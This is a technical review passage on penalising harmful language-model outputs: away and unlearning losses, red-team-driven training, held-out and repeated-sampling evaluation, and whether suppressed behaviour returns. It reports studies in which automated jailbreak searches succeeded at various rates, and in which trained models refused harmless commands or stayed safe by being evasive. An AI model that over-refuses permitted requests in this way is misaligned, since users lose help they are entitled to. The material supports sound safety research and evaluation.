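The away loss has the form of the unlikelihood loss, but as written it uses the likelihood of the whole text, P, instead of each token's probability. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by P / (1 − P). For a text of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, P is about 0.001 and the update almost vanishes. A search program therefore kept rewriting the inputs during training to make t likely again. If it raised each token's probability to 0.95, the multiplier would be about 1.5. A fixed file of failures would soon stop having any effect, so training with this loss requires a constant supply of new ones.

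Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to Mistral 7B for 500 updates. The same kind of search then succeeded on 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% against the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 30.2% against the 13-billion-parameter version. The training helped against every attack they tried, but less against the attacks least like the search, such as rewriting by another language model. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, and Mistral's own chat version scored 6.5. The chat version had entirely different training, so the gap does not measure how much the away and toward losses lowered the score.

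Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found a problem that did not show up in the MT-Bench score. The trained model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a blunt request for bomb instructions but answered a polite one. Most harmful requests in the training data were commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands. This led it to refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones, and a developer could easily repeat the mistake by training on a file of failures that one red model wrote in one style.

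Xhonneux and colleagues kept the paired losses but altered the numerical vectors that represent the input's words instead of searching for new wordings, which cut the computation for the whole training by a factor of at least 299. They also replaced the away loss with gradient ascent and a cut-off, because they could not produce a model that was both robust and useful with −log(1 − p). Their version of the model refused far fewer harmless commands. In a test of 40 harmful requests, attacks in which another model rewrote the request succeeded on 10% instead of 40%.

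They also tried a preference loss, which compares the refusal with the harmful text and needs no retain set. One of their models, Phi-3 Mini, then resisted every attack in the main tests. But when they trained Gemma with this loss on unaltered inputs, it became no more robust. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had achieved strong protection using DPO on plain requests, so disguised or altered inputs are not always necessary. The two experiments used different models, losses and harmful texts, and neither isolates the reason for the different results.

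### Negative rewards and fresh answers

Reinforcement learning uses new replies instead of the recorded one. The developer keeps only the input, has the current model answer it, and scores the new replies. Zhu and colleagues improved models' mathematics by only penalizing wrong solutions, as judged by a program. They also trained models on only the correct solutions and on both kinds. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard test, for a single try and for at least one success in 256 tries.

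| Training | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Lower the likelihood of wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Raise the likelihood of correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with a tenth of the weight on correct solutions | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training only on wrong solutions nearly matched the full method's first-try accuracy. It also preserved the variety of the model's solutions, which training on correct ones reduced.

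Two things limit the update. As with gradient ascent, it hardly changes the probability of common words that the model is nearly sure of. The loss also stops lowering a token's probability once that probability has fallen by a fifth since the model wrote the solution. The model then has to make the same mistake again before training penalises it further. Even with these limits, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates unless training also gave a small weight to correct solutions.

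Success also depends on what the model can already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks of different difficulty. Training on wrong answers alone was effective where the model was already strong, as in mathematics, but training on correct answers worked better where it was weak, as in some logic tasks.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to alignment in general. It argues that errors are discrete and can be listed, while good answers vary with context, so specifying what to avoid is more efficient. As training removes the errors, probability should shift to good answers. The paper counts Yao and colleagues' penalty as a success, but training with that penalty produced mostly blank or nonsensical answers. The premise is also doubtful for insults, because a list can include "you're boring" but can't cover every way of making someone feel unwelcome.

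### What changes when the bad answers are harmful

The success in mathematics depends partly on the checker giving blank or garbled solutions a negative reward, as it does for any other wrong answer. A harm classifier would classify the same text as harmless, so the developer also needs a scorer that gives useless replies a negative reward.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) takes roughly this approach. It rewards safety on harmful prompts, using a moderation classifier, and helpfulness on harmless ones, and it adds ambiguous prompts to limit refusals. Two separate rewards gave a better balance between safety and refusals than one general score. This division suits requests for dangerous instructions better than it suits DeepMind's failures, many of which were insults in answer to innocent questions. Those questions would count as harmless prompts, so the safety reward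 would not apply to the insults, and only the helpfulness reward could penalize them.

Varied answers are also more useful in mathematics, where one correct solution in 256 tries is a success, than with harmful requests, where one harmful answer in 256 tries is a failure. A method that preserves unusual answers may preserve the rare harmful ones as well.

Scores for harm are less clear-cut than a check of whether an answer is correct. Zhu and colleagues point out that this can cause a problem when a method subtracts the average score of a batch before each update, as many do. If a question draws eight rude replies, the mildest can end up with a positive score, and training then makes it more likely. Fixed rewards of +1 and −1 avoid this because a wrong solution never earns a positive reward.

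Fresh sampling also penalises a harmful reply less often as the reply becomes rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a helper alongside the main model to write bad answers that the main model might still give. Gradient ascent makes the main model less likely to give these answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning maintains its average quality.

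For a reward r and a positive number β, the helper aims to write each answer y with a probability proportional to

p(y | x) e^(−βr).

The first factor favours answers to which the current main model assigns high probability, and the second favours those with low rewards. The helper's target changes as the main model does. The penalised answers come from the helper, but the helper is trained to imitate the main model's remaining failures.

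In a small test, the researchers gave DistilGPT2 the words "This man is a" and limited it to two more tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of a list of bad words, mostly swear words, instead of estimating it from samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first, then barely at all. With the helper, the probability kept falling and ended far lower, while the average reward was nearly the same.

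They then tested models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary and provocative prompts. The helper again gave a better balance between average quality and the rate of very bad answers. But it doubles the computation per update, and when the main model still had much to learn, ordinary training with twice as many updates did better. The same reward model guided the training and scored the results, so any harm it fails to detect would affect neither. The researchers also warn that someone could steal or leak the helper, which is trained to be harmful.

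This method is the closest one here to the DeepMind proposal, and it avoids stale records. Its results show that adding a direct penalty to reinforcement learning on toxic text can train the model against failures too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Zhao and colleagues did not test this on large models, and they expect the helper to have more trouble finding failures in a model that starts out well behaved.

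### How laboratories have used red-team findings

Published accounts from 2022 and 2023 describe two laboratories that used harmful text in training without directly penalizing recorded replies. These accounts are too old to establish what developers do now. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google reported good results on toxicity with PaLM 2, a large model released in 2023, from adding markers to only a fraction of the training text.

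Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic turned failures into preference pairs in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In 38,961 conversations, 324 crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies from an AI assistant. At each turn, the assistant offered two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. This produced a comparison for every turn with almost no extra effort, although both replies in a pair could be harmful, or neither.

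The pairs trained a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. Anthropic used that model in two ways:

- **Reinforcement learning** trained the assistant to write replies with high scores.
- **Rejection sampling** left the assistant's parameters alone. It drew 16 replies, and the worker saw only the two with the best scores.

The recorded replies therefore influenced the assistant only through the scorer. One advantage is that a scorer can judge replies no worker ever saw, whereas a penalty on the recorded replies affects unseen ones only if it generalizes.

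Assistants trained with reinforcement learning became harder to provoke as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Assistants that used rejection sampling were the hardest to defeat by the workers' own ratings, but Ganguli and colleagues observed that they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. Because a model can avoid all harm by refusing to help, the researchers had also trained the scorer on comparisons of helpfulness.

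## Whether a lower likelihood means the fault is fixed

After training a chatbot to make its recorded harmful answers less likely, a developer can easily check that those answers have become improbable. To conclude that the chatbot no longer gives harmful answers of this kind, the developer must also assume that the likelihood of one recorded answer reflects what the model writes, and that the training inputs represent what users will type. The developer must further assume that an average improvement holds for individual inputs and will survive later training.

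### A dramatic loss and harmful answers

Yao and colleagues found that the loss was a poor guide to the output when they ran gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful replies, including a slur when asked for insults about someone's smelly hair. The harmful replies stopped only after about 1,000 batches. The loss on harmful answers kept out of training was no more informative. They therefore advise continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has shot up.

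How striking this is depends on whether the loss of 60 is a total or an average per token. The paper's formula adds up the loss over all the tokens of an answer, but training software often reports the average. If 60 is the total for a 60-token answer, a typical token would have a probability of 0.37, which is unremarkable for ordinary English. If it is the average per token, the model would have almost ruled out the recorded wording and would be giving harmful answers in other words. Either way, a developer could not tell from the number whether the model was safe.

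The model had not written the penalised answers itself, so it could avoid them and still give harmful answers of its own. Even when a model is penalised for answers it did write, it can still produce paraphrases of them.

A more direct check is to ask the recorded question many times and judge the answers. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, give an upper limit on the chance that the next answer will be bad. If none of n sampled answers is harmful, their limit reduces to

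1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With α at 5%, 100 clean answers show only that the chance is below about 3%, and 1,000 clean answers that it is below 0.3%. One harmful answer in 100 raises the limit to 4.7%. To show that a chatbot gives out a phone number less than once in a million tries, a developer would need about three million clean answers to that one question.

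The limit assumes a perfect judge, and it applies only to the input and sampling settings used in the test. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage of the suppressed facts depends heavily on one setting, top-p, which restricts each choice to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. At 0.2, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and drawing more answers hardly increased leakage. At 1.0, every token is available, and leakage rose steeply with the number of answers. In one example, a model trained with NPO never gave an author's real name in 128 answers at the low setting, but gave it at the high one. A test should therefore use the settings that users will get.

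### Testing on inputs the model has not trained on

A good answer to an input used in training may show only that the model has learned that input. Developers can avoid this problem by excluding some identified failures from training and using these held-out failures only for measurement.

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) gives an early example of both kinds of test. More than 350 people red-teamed the models, and Meta used data from these exercises for further training. It then tested each new version on the prompts that had drawn harmful responses from earlier ones, and on average the new version rejected 90% of them. Because data from the same exercises had gone into training, that figure is weak evidence of how the models would handle new prompts.

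Meta also counted how many successful prompts each tester wrote per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The drop is better evidence because the testers were writing new prompts, although changes in their skill or tactics could also affect the rate. The example is useful for its measurements rather than its method, because Meta's safety training did not consist of penalizing recorded answers.

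Suppose a developer has 200 identified failures, trains on 100 and holds out the other 100. After training, the model stops giving harmful answers to 95 of the trained inputs but only 40 of the held-out ones. Pooling the two groups gives a success rate of 67.5%, which describes neither. The 40% is the relevant rate for new inputs, and with only 100 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

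Even the 40% may be too generous. Each failure entered the file because of a single sampled answer, and the original model might answer the same question harmlessly the next time. The developer should therefore put the questions to the original model again. The results might look like this:

| Inputs | Harmful answers from the original model, asked again | Harmful answers from the repaired model |
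|---|---|---|
| 100 trained failures | 80 | 5 |
| 100 held-out failures | 80 | 60 |

Half of the 40 apparent repairs would then have happened without any training. Training itself reduces the held-out failures from 80 to 60, or by one quarter. If the same reduction applied to all new questions, a chatbot that offended in 3.7% of its replies, as DeepMind's did, would still offend in about 2.8%. A developer who relied on the 95% figure would expect about 0.2%.

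The result also depends on how the developer divides the file. Suppose 50 of the 100 held-out failures are rewordings of trained questions and 50 concern other subjects. If 36 of the rewordings improve but only four of the others do, the repair works fairly well on familiar questions but barely works on new ones, and the overall 40% doesn't show the difference. When the file is as repetitive as the one from DeepMind's most aggressive search, a random division puts near-copies on both sides, which makes the difference hard to see. The developer should hold out whole kinds of request instead.

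*AutoRed* (2025) shows how much the similarity between training and test prompts can matter. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,000 generated attack prompts. The improvement was large on test prompts in the same style, smaller on a second collection and negligible on a third.

Conversations of different lengths need separate tests too. Perez and colleagues had their red model hold conversations of up to 16 turns with the chatbot. The chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely. Testing a repair only on opening questions could miss failures that only appear in longer conversations.

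Another weakness of held-out failures is that they come from a search against the old model. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) presents a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to find varied attacks. Its researchers collected 1,500 prompts that targeted Llama 2 7B, trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them and held out the other 300. The attack success rate on the held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the repaired model reached 39%. The held-out prompts had been chosen for their effect on the old model, while the new search could adapt to the repaired one. The researchers used refusal training rather than a penalty, but the same thing could happen with any repair.

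Fresh red teaming should also record how much effort each success takes, because the success rate alone can miss an improvement. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) reports a second round of attacks on models fine-tuned on the failures from the first. The success rate fell by 17 to 83 percentage points for Qwen and by at most three for Llama, but even against Llama, the attack needed two to four times as many queries.

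Perez and colleagues suggest training the red model and the chatbot together to repeatedly find and fix failures. Each round uses the latest test inputs as training data, so the next evaluation needs new ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used red-team findings in both its safety training data and its benchmarks. This is sound only if no benchmark prompt, or close variant of one, also appears in the training data.

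A held-out set also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between versions, even if they never train on it. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best held-out score, some of that score is luck. A final set that nobody uses until the developer has chosen a version gives a fairer estimate.

### Inputs that get worse behind a better average

The average log-likelihood of the recorded answers is easy to misread under gradient ascent, because the log-likelihood of a single answer can fall without limit. If the log-likelihoods of ten answers fall by 600 each and those of 90 others do not change, the average falls by 60, which looks like a large improvement in the training log.

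Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, study a related setting, where a developer wants a model to stay safe while it learns an unrelated task. For each safety prompt, they measure how far the log-likelihood of a good answer has fallen since training began. They prove that a limit on the average fall can still allow large falls on some prompts. For example, a limit of 0.1 allows a fall of 2 on 5% of the prompts if the rest stay the same, which makes the good answers to those prompts about seven times less likely. If the log-likelihood rises on other prompts, it can fall even further on the 5%.

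Their method limits the number of prompts that get worse. In the main experiments, the target is for no more than 5% of prompts to fall by more than 0.1. When the next update would break a smoothed version of this limit, the program changes the update's direction just enough to stay within it.

They tested this by fine-tuning three models on data that was half ordinary tasks and half harmful questions and answers. For Qwen 3.5 4B, which was learning to classify the sentiment of sentences, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers on 700 held-out prompts from 35.0% to 54.6%. After fine-tuning with the limit, the share was 34.0%.

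The results for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model show why the share of harmful answers is not enough either. With the limit, this share hardly changed on the same task, going from 54.6% to 53.9%. But when the prompts are ranked by the probability of harm that a classifier gave each answer, the cutoff for the worst tenth rose from 0.78 to 0.84. It also rose on the other two tasks. These rises are only slightly larger than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence of real harm.

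The limit also depends on the likelihood of a fixed set of good answers, which may not reflect what the model writes. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own answers instead in later versions. Their experiments are about preserving safety and do not test a penalty on recorded failures, but averages work the same way in both cases.

A count of harmful answers can hide changes too. Suppose the original model gives 100 harmful answers to 1,000 questions and the retrained one gives 60. Training may have fixed 40 harmful answers and introduced none, or fixed 90 and introduced 50. The second result would be alarming if the 50 new ones were answers to ordinary questions from users. The developer has to compare the two models question by question to tell these results apart. Some answers will change by chance, so the developer also needs to run the original model a second time to see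 how many.

Breaking results down by kind of harm is a useful intermediate step. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tested WildGuard, a model that screens text for harm, after fine-tuning it on a general set of instructions. Attacks succeeded more often in 14 of 22 categories. The increase was 30 percentage points for malware and hacking, but only slight in some categories where no attack had worked before. The samples are small, so the individual figures are rough. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning on specialised subjects made models more vulnerable in particular subcategories of harm while their general abilities held steady.

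### Suppression and removal

A chatbot that has stopped insulting people may have lost the tendency, or it may have kept it in a form that later training can bring back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes three possible results:

- **Behavioural suppression:** the model no longer produces the unwanted text in response to ordinary prompts.
- **Weakened representations:** the material has less influence inside the model but has not disappeared.
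- **True forgetting:** the model behaves like one that never trained on the material.

The survey classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, which should hold only under standard conditions and only against people who can do no more than send prompts. True forgetting would hold even against someone who has the model's parameters. *SoK* (2025), another survey, lists gradient ascent among methods intended for removal. The two surveys are compatible because the first classifies methods by their usual effect and the second by their aim.

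Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that, for practical purposes, an ability counts as removed if restoring it would take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. It notes that researchers dispute whether any existing method truly removes knowledge.

*DETER* (2026) measures how much text on a suppressed subject a model must train on to regain its performance. When the suppression is applied after the main training, models often recover with relatively little further training. Suppressing the subject during the main training gave much better protection, but by the time a failure has been identified, that training is already over.

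The later training doesn't have to be malicious, or even about the same subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model had stopped reproducing a passage from a Harry Potter novel, but started again after training on general descriptions of the characters. The paper's own analysis suggests that similar sentence structure does more than a shared subject to bring suppressed text back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) points out that customers who adapt a model to their own needs can unintentionally bring such text back.

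However, the effect of a penalty can last through some later training. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies models in which training one behaviour also brings out another, unintended one. The researchers used NPO to suppress the unintended behaviour, then trained the model on the intended one. The unintended behaviour did not appear in any of their tests. But they had to know about the link beforehand, and they describe the result only as a proof of principle.

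Most of the evidence about recovery concerns facts, and insults may work differently. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) reports that a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while a method that targeted separate signs of toxicity in several layers reduced it by 6–24%. The paper also cites earlier research on DPO, which found that the internal components that promote toxic text largely remained after training, and that many small changes elsewhere led the model to bypass them. DPO includes a penalty on the rejected answer, so this finding is a reason to expect that the penalties discussed here would also make toxic text less likely without removing the components that promote it, but the research did not test those penalties.

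Suppression may be all a developer needs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that removal and suppression are separate goals and that neither guarantees the other. A model can produce a particular phone number that never appeared in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The goal for the DeepMind chatbot was to stop it from giving out phone numbers, wherever they came from. A developer also wouldn't want a chatbot to forget what an insult is, because it then couldn't help someone who had been insulted.

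The case for suppression is strongest when the developer keeps the parameters private and users can only send prompts. DeepMind's report takes this view and says that making an ability even somewhat harder to restore reduces risk. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a private model through an online service. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) considers whether these developers could reapply the suppression after each customer's training, which would be practical only if it took little enough compute. Once a developer publishes the parameters, nobody can ensure that the suppression is reapplied.

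A developer's own updates can undo a repair even if the model's parameters are private. A chatbot that receives new training every month could start insulting people again without any attack, so the developer needs to repeat the tests after each update.

### What to measure

A sound report of such a repair would contain the following:

| Measurement | What to report |
|---|---|
| Penalised answers | Who or what wrote them, and how likely the model found them before training |
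| Likelihood | The change for each answer and token, and whether any loss is a total or an average |
| Repeated sampling | The number of answers per input, the sampling settings, the number of harmful answers and the resulting upper limit |
| Held-out failures | Results for each kind of request, beside those of the original model on the same inputs |
| Fresh red teaming | The success rate and the effort per success, against both models |
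| Individual inputs | How many improved and how many became harmful, beside a repeat run of the original model |
| Usefulness | The shares of useful, blank and refused answers to ordinary questions and harmless look-alikes |
| Judging | How many verdicts people checked, and the error rate for each model's answers |
| Later training | The same tests after every update and, if the parameters are public, how much training restores the fault |
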